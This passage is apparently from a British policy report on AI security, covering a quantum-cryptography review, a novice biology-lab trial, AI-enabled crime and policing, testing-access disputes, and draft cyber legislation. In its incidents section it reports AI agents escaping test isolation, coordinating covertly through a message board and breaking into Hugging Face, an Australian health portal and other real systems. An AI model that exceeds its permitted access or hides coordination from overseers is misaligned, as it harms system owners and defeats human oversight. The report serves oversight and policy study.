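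Anthropic's attack was in a similar position, with far larger numbers. Vadim Lyubashevsky, a member of the group, told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a figure with 302 digits, would fall well short of breaking the weakest approved versions of the two standards (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The group did find that scaling the standards up in a certain way would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. It also expected someone to improve the attack soon and warned that this could change its verdict.

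Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a formally verified proof doesn't establish what the result means for security. After a computer has confirmed the proof, someone still has to work out whether the theorem applies to the systems that banks and hospitals run.

The immediate effect on policy was to support the existing plan. The group advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, because delay would leave them with older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. The NCSC reached the same conclusion and kept its timetable, under which organisations should finish planning by 2028. It has its own expert mathematicians at GCHQ, so it might have done so without the group. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant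 Encryption*, the group also asked the American standards agency, NIST, to prioritise approving more varied methods, even if some were less efficient. That would change policy, but in December it was too early to know whether NIST would agree.

The group was independent of Anthropic, but some members had other interests. Lyubashevsky works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards and would presumably prefer them to survive. Excluding such people would have removed some of those who understood the mathematics best. Publishing the papers, as Anthropic did, was a better protection because it let anyone check the verdict. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that researchers at the internet company Cloudflare, writing the next day, also thought the attack needed quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists.

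### The trial with 153 novices

Much of the evidence on whether chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons comes from written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial measured the models' ability rather than their safeguards. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions, on tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists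 often use in gene therapy. Staff gave no technical help, and the people judging the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2%), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

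These results do not show that AI was useless to beginners. The researchers had planned for 40% of AI users and 19% of the others to finish, and outside forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

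The tasks were easier than a real weapons project in some ways, since the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to join the steps together. The models dated from mid-2025, apart from two that arrived in the last weeks of the study, so the result is weak evidence about today's AI.

No government has publicly credited the trial with a change in its rules. The trial's main lesson for policy is that a body such as AISI needs laboratory trials as well as question sets, and has to repeat the trials as models improve. Each trial takes months, and several new models may come out before the results are available.

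### Access and computing power

The trial depended on models without their usual filters, which customers can't normally buy. Outside researchers who want more than the public product generally need the developer's help. Even AISI could not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and a university has much less to offer a company in return for access.

Companies have some reason to be careful about giving testers access to their models. Researchers at RUSI, who held three workshops with 39 experts, found no standard procedure for withdrawing that access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Testers may therefore keep it indefinitely after finishing their work, and a spy who broke into a tester's computer could then reach the model too. Universities are frequent targets. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat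 from hostile nations* cites a Microsoft warning that almost half of British higher education institutions faced attacks or breaches every week.

RUSI's researchers proposed common rules for granting, monitoring and ending access. The Alan Turing Institute wanted every academic institution to give new staff accredited training in research security. Both would make it harder for companies to refuse access on security grounds, but neither would require companies to grant it.

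Universities are also short of computing power, which partly explains why they build so few notable models. The British government's main remedy is Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025. It has about 5,400 specialised AI chips, enough for serious experiments but far fewer than a leading company uses. The shortage matters most for studies that require training large models. It matters less for work like the Review Group's, which needed mathematicians, or the novice trial, which needed a laboratory.

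### Secrecy

Independent reviewers can check work only if someone gives them access to it. The Review Group had Anthropic's papers and could review them, but independent researchers could not check the encryption weaknesses announced on 5 December because they had no access to them.

Even a short period of secrecy can cause trouble. On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the Review Group's website without explaining what was coming, and many people feared that AI had broken the internet's encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen the research early, asked afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). He had ended up reassuring cryptocurrency owners on the company's behalf. A brief notice from Anthropic that no system in use was at risk would not have helped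 attackers, and might have prevented much of the alarm.

### Staff and money

In 2011, new AI PhDs in the US and Canada were about equally likely to join a company or a university. By 2022, 71% went to companies and 20% to universities, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index. Government also competes for researchers. The AI Security Institute reports that it has hired experts from leading academic laboratories, which can strengthen public testing but leave fewer people to do independent research. LASR's doctoral places are one remedy, but there are only ten, a British doctorate usually takes three or four years, and companies may then hire the graduates. Joint posts would let universities keep some of these people part-time, but would make it harder to tell who is independent of whom.

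Researchers also take money from the organisations whose claims they examine. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers founded, helped pay for the novice trial. The Forum and the other named funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues disclosed this and said the funders had no authority over the design. They had also registered their main measure before the trial began, which made it hard to pick a more convenient one afterwards.

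Commercial interests can influence recommendations more directly. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models for developers and governments. They disclose that several of the paper's proposals, including new auditing rules, could expand the market for Irregular's services. The proposals may still be good, but a minister should want to hear from someone who wouldn't profit from them.

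Public money also comes with conditions. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The report has an academic chair, Yoshua Bengio, and an advisory panel with members from many countries, which makes it harder for one government to control the conclusions. LASR has less protection from government control, because the agencies that might use its research are also its partners. Ministers could give part of the research budget to a funder outside the security agencies and let academics choose the projects, including studies of how well AISI and the NCSC do their work.

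## What do the police and the National Crime Agency do?

Police officers can search a suspect's home, which neither AISI nor a university can do, and what they find shows how criminals use AI in practice. An FBI investigation into a private forum for child abusers led to Robert Chown, an IT worker in south London who had posed online as a teenage boy to coerce children around the world. Investigators seized two devices and found over 2,000 indecent images and 204 Google Translate entries that turned sexual instructions from English into Russian and Polish. Machine translation is one of the oldest everyday uses of AI, and testing frontier models would not have revealed that Chown was using it this way. The NCA and child protection services also identified and protected a 12-year-old girl whom Chown had photographed in person. Chown received a 25-year sentence, seven years of it on licence,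 according to the National Crime Agency's *Online Harms* (2026).

Police also hear from victims who don't contact AI companies. Someone who loses their savings to a scam will call the bank or the police, not the developer of the chatbot that wrote the messages.

The police can damage a gang without arresting its leaders. In February 2024 the NCA led an international operation against LockBit, a group that rented out ransomware. Officers took over its website and servers and later named its alleged leader, who was in Russia. The gang was back online within days, but it had lost the trust of many criminals who rented its software. AI companies have no power to seize a gang's servers, though they can close its accounts.

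### What criminals use AI for

In March 2025 CETaS, the Turing's policy centre, published *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), which concluded that criminals were still at an early stage in using AI but that their use of it was accelerating substantially. The clearest evidence concerned financial crime, child sexual abuse material, romance scams and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other details).

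Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* reports that researchers spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe. Interviews are a good way to learn about new techniques early, but they can't show how common they are.

*AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes a workshop that CETaS helped run in the same month, with examples from three kinds of crime. Fraudsters had used deepfake video to impersonate people and obtain bank transfers, some worth tens of millions of pounds. Romance scammers had used multilingual chatbots to handle several victims at once. Abusers had adapted image models to produce pictures of child abuse.

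In romance scams, the number of people a scammer can talk to matters more than the quality of the messages. A scammer who can keep up 20 conversations by hand might keep up 500 with a chatbot. Even if the chatbot were only a fifth as persuasive, the scammer would take money from five times as many people.

The study's main proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the NCA's National Cyber Crime Unit, funded by the Home Office. According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), the taskforce would collect data across law enforcement on how criminals use AI and keep a central database of the tools they misuse. It would also look for the steps at which criminals struggle to adopt AI, and work with companies and security agencies to make those steps harder. For example, a scammer with an excellent chatbot still needs a bank account to receive the money, and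 the money laundering taskforce already looks for such accounts.

### What exists now

Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reported that the NCA promised to "closely examine" the recommendations. More than a year later, the government set up something similar in a different organisation. PoliceAI, a national centre hosted by the College of Policing, opened on 10 June 2026 with about 50 staff and £75 million over three years. According to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), it includes a Threat Hub that coordinates the police response to criminal misuse of AI and will give forces training and tools for detecting deepfakes.

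This is less than CETaS asked for. Most of PoliceAI's first projects are meant to save officers time, for example by preparing case files or searching CCTV. The government's launch announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, promises a public register of the AI tools that police use, whereas CETaS wanted a database of the tools that criminals use. The Threat Hub is also outside the NCA, which has the intelligence on organised gangs and many of the contacts abroad.

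That separation may not last. The government plans to merge the NCA and counter-terrorism policing into a National Police Service, which PoliceAI would also join. The merger could bring the Threat Hub and the NCA's investigators together, though it will occupy many of their managers while criminals adopt new tools. The government has also announced an Online Crime Centre as part of its fraud strategy. Graeme Biggar, the NCA's head, said the centre would speed up data sharing between government and industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCA Boss Warns That Teens Are Being “Radicalized” Online*.

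### Did AI make crime worse in 2025?

A year after the CETaS study, the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* said technology was driving "a large-scale transformation" of organised crime. Like the CETaS study, it found AI most visible in fraud and child abuse images. But the NCA's ratings for the year to September 2025 were less dramatic than its language.

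| Type of crime | Change in threat | Change in harm | How offenders used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | None | None | Realistic images and videos |
| Fraud | None | Increase | Better scripts, translation and tailored emails |
| Cybercrime | None | Increase | Gradually improving malware |
| Illicit finance | Increase | None | False documents to pass identity checks |

The ratings are consistent with CETaS's finding of acceleration. A fraudster who switches from writing his own emails to using a chatbot increases the use of AI, but not necessarily the amount of fraud. The NCA also rates the whole threat, and some of these crimes were already at a very high level. But the ratings are evidence against any claim that AI had already caused a general crime wave. The greater harm from cybercrime came from a few very damaging attacks, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover, and the NCA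 judged that hackers' overall abilities had not increased.

The ratings also cover a period before Mythos and the other strong hacking models of 2026, so they are of little use for judging cybercrime since then. The NCA expected the overall threat from organised crime to keep growing over the next 18 months.

### Child abuse images

The police, a charity, AI companies and lawmakers have worked together most closely on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds abuse images online and works to remove them. Its analysts found 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *New guidance for parents and carers*. The analysts placed 65% of the 2025 videos in Category A, the most severe legal category.

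That is a 265-fold increase, but from a very low base, because AI video tools were still poor in 2024. The charity's count of reports of AI-made abuse material rose much less, from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). One report can cover a web page with many files, so the two measures can grow at very different rates. Both depend on where analysts look. The figures are strong evidence that the problem is growing, but they don't show how many offenders are involved.

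Some of the images show real children. A criminal gang copied photographs of pupils from a British school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of them, and demanded money from the school to keep the images offline. The IWF helped stop people from uploading them. In July 2026 the IWF and the NCA advised parents to limit who can see pictures of their children, and advertised the advice on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

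Realistic AI-generated abuse images could waste police time, because an officer who finds a new image has to work out whether there is a real child to rescue. They also make phone scans less useful. Border Force can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for images that police already know about, but a newly generated image won't match anything in the database.

Making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including AI-made ones, was already a crime in Britain. In 2024 a court jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years after he used Daz 3D, a modelling program, to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images, which he sold to order, according to The Independent's *New crackdown on AI images of child sexual abuse*. Police caught him through an undercover officer in an online chatroom.

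The law did not cover the tools, however. Offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse pictures and selling the results. The IWF found a web page with links to models adapted to reproduce the faces of 128 named victims. If police seized such a model from a laptop that held no images, possessing it was not a crime. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses this with three changes:

- a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model or other tool designed to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years
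- an extension of the existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to cover guides to making such images with AI
- a new offence of running or helping to run an online service with the intention of facilitating child abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years

The first offence applies only to tools made or adapted for this purpose. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says AI developers won't be criminalised if offenders misuse their models. A company that releases a general image model with weak safeguards therefore commits no offence under this section, even if abusers adapt thousands of copies. This protects honest developers, but the police must pursue each adapted copy separately.

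The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers are bringing it into force in stages. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June. In August the official text still marked all three changes as not in force. Until ministers bring them into force, police who find one of these models have to rely on older offences, such as possession of the images themselves.

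The old law also obstructed safety testing, because a developer checking whether its model would produce abuse images could break the law by creating one. The new Act lets ministers authorise organisations to run these tests, and the government named AI developers and the IWF as likely candidates. Testers would also be able to check for extreme pornography and sexual images made without consent.

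The Independent reported that the change would require AI models to have safeguards. The government describes a weaker change, under which developers could legally test their safeguards but nobody would be obliged to test.

### The criminal misuse team

The joint AI Security Institute (AISI) and Home Office team on criminal misuse was meant to make child abuse images a key focus. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes its method. The researchers identify the stages of a crime at which AI could help most, then test whether models do help at those stages. Experts also role-play as criminals, and the team looks for signs of misuse in anonymised records of conversations with AI. Serious-crime specialists elsewhere in government advise on what real offenders do, though they can only describe the crimes they recognise as involving AI.

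The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested models on fraud, as CETaS had urged, and found that text-based models gave fraudsters only limited practical help. "Uncensored" models that anyone can download, which lack the usual safeguards, helped noticeably more than models that have them. The tests left out fake voices, images and video, which many newer scams rely on, so they probably understate what fraudsters can do with AI.

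### How a report gets from an AI company to the police

Suppose a British user uploads a child abuse image to an American chatbot. The company's software may recognise the file's fingerprint or flag the picture as likely abuse, and an employee may then check it. American law doesn't require the company to search for child abuse material, but it does require the company to report any apparent material it knows about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house.

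The American centre passes reports with a British connection to the NCA. The NCA tries to identify the user from details such as the internet address, and may send the case to a local police force. Officers can then apply for a warrant to search the user's home and seize devices. Britain's Online Safety Act also provides for regulated services to report abuse material to the NCA. However, in early 2026 the Act did not clearly cover chatbots that were not part of a social network or search engine, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026).

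The NCA received over 92,000 referrals from online platforms in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Technology accelerating crime, boosts case for national police service says NCA chief* reported that such referrals had risen by a third in two years. Biggar put arrests for child sexual abuse at 1,000 a month, or about one for every eight referrals. This ratio is only a rough guide, since several referrals can concern one person and many arrests start with a report from a victim or a teacher. Still, the police can't investigate every referral in depth, and poor ones take time away from children in danger.

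Companies mostly set their own thresholds for reporting threats of violence to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, over conversations about violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not report it, because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. In February 2026 the user killed eight people. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, and later said that it would have reported the account under its revised rules.

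Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. But the Canadian police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken away guns that they later returned. If the police had also known about the conversations that OpenAI knew about, both the conversations and the guns would have looked more serious.

A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence. Its software correctly flags 900 of them, but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Of every 12 people flagged, 11 are then innocent. They might include novelists, worried parents and victims describing what happened to them.

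Employees can filter out most of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations. Any remaining mistake could send police to an innocent person's home. Some people with violent thoughts might also stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help. These harms are easier to justify for child abuse images, where the file itself is usually evidence of a crime, than for angry or frightening words. Companies could publish how many reports they make about threats and how many the police found useful, so that outsiders could judge where the threshold for reporting should be.

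### What limits the police

Most of the people who commit these crimes are abroad, where British police cannot arrest them. The National Assessment Centre (2026), the NCA's intelligence assessment unit, describes fraud against British victims as typically "overseas, online and tech-enabled". The NCA says that criminals in other countries carry out the vast majority of cyber attacks. After other internet services cut them off in 2025, some fraudsters continued for a time through Starlink's satellites.

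Even a suspect in Britain can be hard to identify. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. But IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that anonymous accounts, national borders and difficulty getting data from platforms hindered investigations into images made with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. An agreement with the US has let British authorities demand data directly from American companies since 2022. It covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which probably excludes many cases involving a single deepfake.

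Models that people download are even harder to police, because no developer can see the requests and refer them. CETaS was particularly worried about downloadable Chinese models with fewer safeguards. Asked about crime and open-source AI in November 2025, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones pointed to the duties in the Online Safety Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime* (2025). Those duties apply to online services, and a person running a model offline isn't using one. The ban on possessing adapted abuse models will help once it is in force, but officers will still have to find the computers that hold them.

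The police also don't know how much crime involves AI. Forces in England and Wales recorded 104,266 child sexual abuse offences in the year to September 2025, at least 42% of them with an online element, but those totals don't separate out offences involving AI. CETaS has proposed that police systematically log the tools criminals misuse, which suggests that they weren't already doing so. Adding a question about AI to the crime report form would help a little, but the victim of a well-written scam can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and an officer may find out only after seizing the scammer's computer.

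That takes skills many forces lack. The Home Office has funded a national network of specialist cyber crime officers since 2017, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). PoliceAI has about 50 staff for 43 forces, little more than one person each. AI can make up for some of the shortage. In one kidnapping case it processed 800 hours of video in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early. The government chose that example to promote PoliceAI, so it may not be typical. Large trials on digital evidence are due to run until 2027.

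AI also makes evidence easier to dispute. The NCA thinks criminals are likely to try using deepfakes in court to support false alibis or to discredit witnesses and jurors. It also expects juries to give less weight to genuine CCTV as people get used to realistic fakes. Police may then need more supporting evidence even for crimes that don't involve AI, such as burglary.

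## What can the state require, and what depends on consent?

Nobody in Britain can authorise AISI to examine an unreleased model against its developer's wishes, although a court can authorise police to search a suspect's home. AISI relies on voluntary agreements, which were enough for a long time. In June 2026 Lloyd told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. Less than three months later, Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not seen.

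### The access dispute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. It had let American testers examine the model but not AISI, the first time it had excluded AISI from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

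AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that no organisation outside the US had the model. However, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and its relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is a fair defence when it comes to abilities, because if two rival models are about equally good at hacking, officials can learn a lot about one by testing the other. It doesn't work for safeguards, because each company builds its own, and testing OpenAI's filters won't reveal a hole in Anthropic's.

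On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The stated reason, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. If that is right, the pressure came at least partly from the US government, and the companies' own protectionism may have played little part.

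A senior American official told Politico that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's publication of its results on the first Mythos model in the spring, six days after Anthropic announced it. Perhaps American testers had already finished by then, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

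A company can refuse a request, but it would think hard before doing so because the same government had already used export controls that year to stop Anthropic from supplying its latest models to foreigners.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". LBC's claim that the minister's lobbying had reversed a White House ban goes further than the announcement supports. The Indian Express noted that Narayan did not name all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only model Narayan named is Google's, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

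It has not been confirmed whether AISI has ever examined Mythos 5.1, whether it now receives OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before the public does, or whether American testers still test them first. It is also unclear what Britain offered in return, if anything. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

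If AISI had to wait for American officials to test a model first, it would have less time before release, even if it always got access eventually. Suppose a developer finishes a model three weeks before its release date, and AISI needs two weeks to test it. If American officials take the first two weeks, AISI has one week left. It can then drop half its tests or finish them a week after release.

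### Who found out, and who could act

While officials were negotiating over tests, they learned that some tests had gone wrong. In May 2026 more than 2,000 malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a public library of code that programmers download and reuse. Researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. In June an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's health data portal. In July OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and reached the database behind its live service.

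About 1,200 agents took part in the test that led to the July attack. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but reportedly communicated through a message board. Over several days they exchanged 70,000 messages and files without anyone noticing, and 700 of the agents then carried out the attack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. OpenAI's staff had the best chance of seeing the messages because OpenAI was running the test, while Hugging Face could see only the intrusion.

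The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and it found comparable incidents. A configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet, so models that had been told they were in a simulation were entering real systems. Anthropic reported this in July and added to the report in September. It deserves credit for checking, but the owners of those systems had to depend on an accident at another company to prompt the search.

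The Australian public waited longest. The agent entered the portal in June, and officials disclosed it about three months later, on 23 September. Neal Swaelens, who runs the company Manifold Security, complained to Infosecurity Magazine that the break-in took months "to be detected and disclosed". Slow detection and slow disclosure need different remedies. A legal deadline can stop an organisation from keeping quiet about a break-in it has discovered, but it doesn't help with one that nobody has noticed. To detect those, someone has to watch what the agents are doing. Swaelens's point is sound, although he sells security software and so has an interest in this second remedy.

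Reporting incidents earlier could also have prevented later ones. If someone had traced the RubyGems packages to their source in May and told OpenAI, other developers and the testing institutes, some of them might have checked their test environments before June.

OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the agents and suspend the tests. The victims could close accounts and disconnect machines, but they could not reach the agents. The Australian government could demand an explanation, and its police could have pursued a human attacker, but there was apparently none. A British victim would have been in the same position. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) could have helped it recover, and AISI could have studied the agents with OpenAI's permission, but neither could have ordered OpenAI to halt the tests.

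On 13 October MPs on Byrne's committee questioned the frontier companies. According to Constantin, when asked about rogue AI, OpenAI's witness replied, "I cannot assure the committee", and said that more incidents might come to light. This was probably the only honest answer, because a company that learns about break-ins by reviewing old records can't promise that it has found them all.

In written evidence quoted by LBC, OpenAI told the committee that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms". Anthropic also wrote that governments must set the rules. These statements offer some reassurance to ministers who worry that regulation will drive developers away, though a company can support rules in general more easily than it can accept a particular one.

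### The government's plan

The first of the measures that Narayan announced on 12 October was a plan for the next incident. The NCSC, AISI and the culture department, which now handles cyber policy for the wider economy, are to work out how to respond to AI agents and contain them. If an administrator finds an unknown agent in a hospital's network at night, someone has to identify the developer, find an employee there who can stop the agent, and decide whether to disconnect machines that patients depend on. Officials can agree all this in advance with the developers' consent and without a new law. A list of night-time telephone numbers might speed up the response more than a power to issue fines would.

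The Cabinet Office announced that the government would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and would support "AI verification", which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. Airlines have reported near misses for decades because near collisions often have the same causes as crashes and happen far more often.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the government's noncommittal wording. Polo told ITPro that the government would "consider" stronger protections, "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and "look at" near-miss reporting, and that developers would have no new obligation. That was accurate on 12 October, but a week later the government tabled an amendment to the Bill that partly answers the criticism.

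### What the Bill would require

Britain's most critical services have had legal security duties since 2018. The Bill would extend these duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and would tighten reporting rules. An organisation would have to send its regulator and the NCSC a first notice within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). It would have to report a serious breach of its systems even if its services were still running.

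Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and enters an English hospital's network at 9 a.m. on Monday. The developer's staff spot the escape at noon that day, but the hospital doesn't detect the intrusion until 9 a.m. on Thursday. Under the Bill, the hospital's first notice is then due on Friday morning and its fuller report on Sunday morning. If the developer has no duty to tell anyone, it can stay silent, and the hospital loses 69 hours in which it could have protected its patients' records, even if it meets both deadlines.

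The Bill already contains a model for closing that gap. It would require a company that manages a hospital's IT to work out which customers an incident had probably harmed, tell them about it and keep them informed. A similar duty could require AI developers to warn the owner of any British system that their agents had entered.

It is uncertain how close the government's amendment comes to this. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment, tabled on 19 October, is meant to help the government learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats. The government will consult industry before setting out the details in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act.

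Two critics describe the Bill's new AI powers very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that they are sweeping. On this reading, if a British energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models, and punish it for refusing. Smith also complained that Parliament had little time to examine the clause, which was introduced at the last main stage for amendments.

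Miller, whose company HelmGuard works in security, argues in *Cyber security* that the powers are too weak. The paper describes a clause that lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. The clause may not cover a business that never monitored its agents, because that business had no oversight to lose. When MPs debated the Bill on 24 November, Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, and the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

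Both critics could be right, because a broadly worded power has no effect until ministers make rules under it. Polo's objection still has force because the government may soon be able to impose duties on developers, but it hasn't yet said which duties, on which developers, or when. A minister who can't think of an example is also poorly placed to write the rules. Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, so it will have less chance to correct mistakes.

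Reporting near misses remains largely voluntary. HelmGuard monitored its own AI agents and caught one trying to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. Its defences stopped the agent before an incident occurred, so under the Bill as Miller describes it, the company could choose whether to tell anyone. Ministers could start by requiring reports from the few frontier developers, whose near misses are the most informative about everyone else's risk, and leave out small businesses. If every business had to report each odd action by each agent, the NCSC might receive as many low-value reports as the National Crime Agency gets from banks.

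The Bill also has a gap in its coverage, because its main duties fall on essential services. It might not have applied to the Australian portal, which was a government website, or to the Department for Work and Pensions, which is a government department. Andy Burnham disclosed in late November that a cyber attack that left some of the department's services offline for more than a week was "AI-enabled".

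The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. The delayed National Cyber Action Plan was still unpublished in the first week of December. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI.

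### Powers that Parliament debated

Some members wanted to go much further. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs from several parties and the campaign group Control AI supported it. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills, and could have challenged an order in the High Court.

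Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, later proposed a similar power in the Lords. The government rejected it, arguing that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere. The second argument is weak, because few national laws stop a harm everywhere. A better objection is that the AI would often be running in another country. OpenAI's agents were presumably not running in British data centres when they entered the Australian portal, so a British minister could not have stopped them. Andrea Miotti, the founder of Control AI, pointed out that the power would be useful against an attack run from British data centres.

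Ministers had seemed open to something like this. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

Lionel Tarassenko proposed three amendments on legal powers for AISI, and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. Another peer, John Birt, wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the Bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. The government resisted a single regulator, according to Mondaq.

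Giving AISI legal powers would solve less than it might seem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but the condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. The model could still have affected Britain, because AI agents can attack British systems from abroad.

### Would binding duties cost Britain its access?

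Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the government's case most fully on 6 December, in an interview reported in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had suggested that AI developers must allow independent testing of their models. Asked whether Parliament should compel them to, Reynolds said Britain might lose access to the most advanced models as a result, which would be "counterproductive" given the competition between the US and China. He said that having rules but "no one to regulate" was just as bad as having all the companies and no rules. He preferred preparation, work with partners and a stronger British industry.

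Reynolds has a good argument against compulsory testing before release. If British law had required it in September, London could have demanded that Anthropic and OpenAI hand over their models while Washington asked them not to. The companies would almost certainly have sided with Washington. They might then have withheld the models from British customers, leaving British hospitals and banks with weaker defences.

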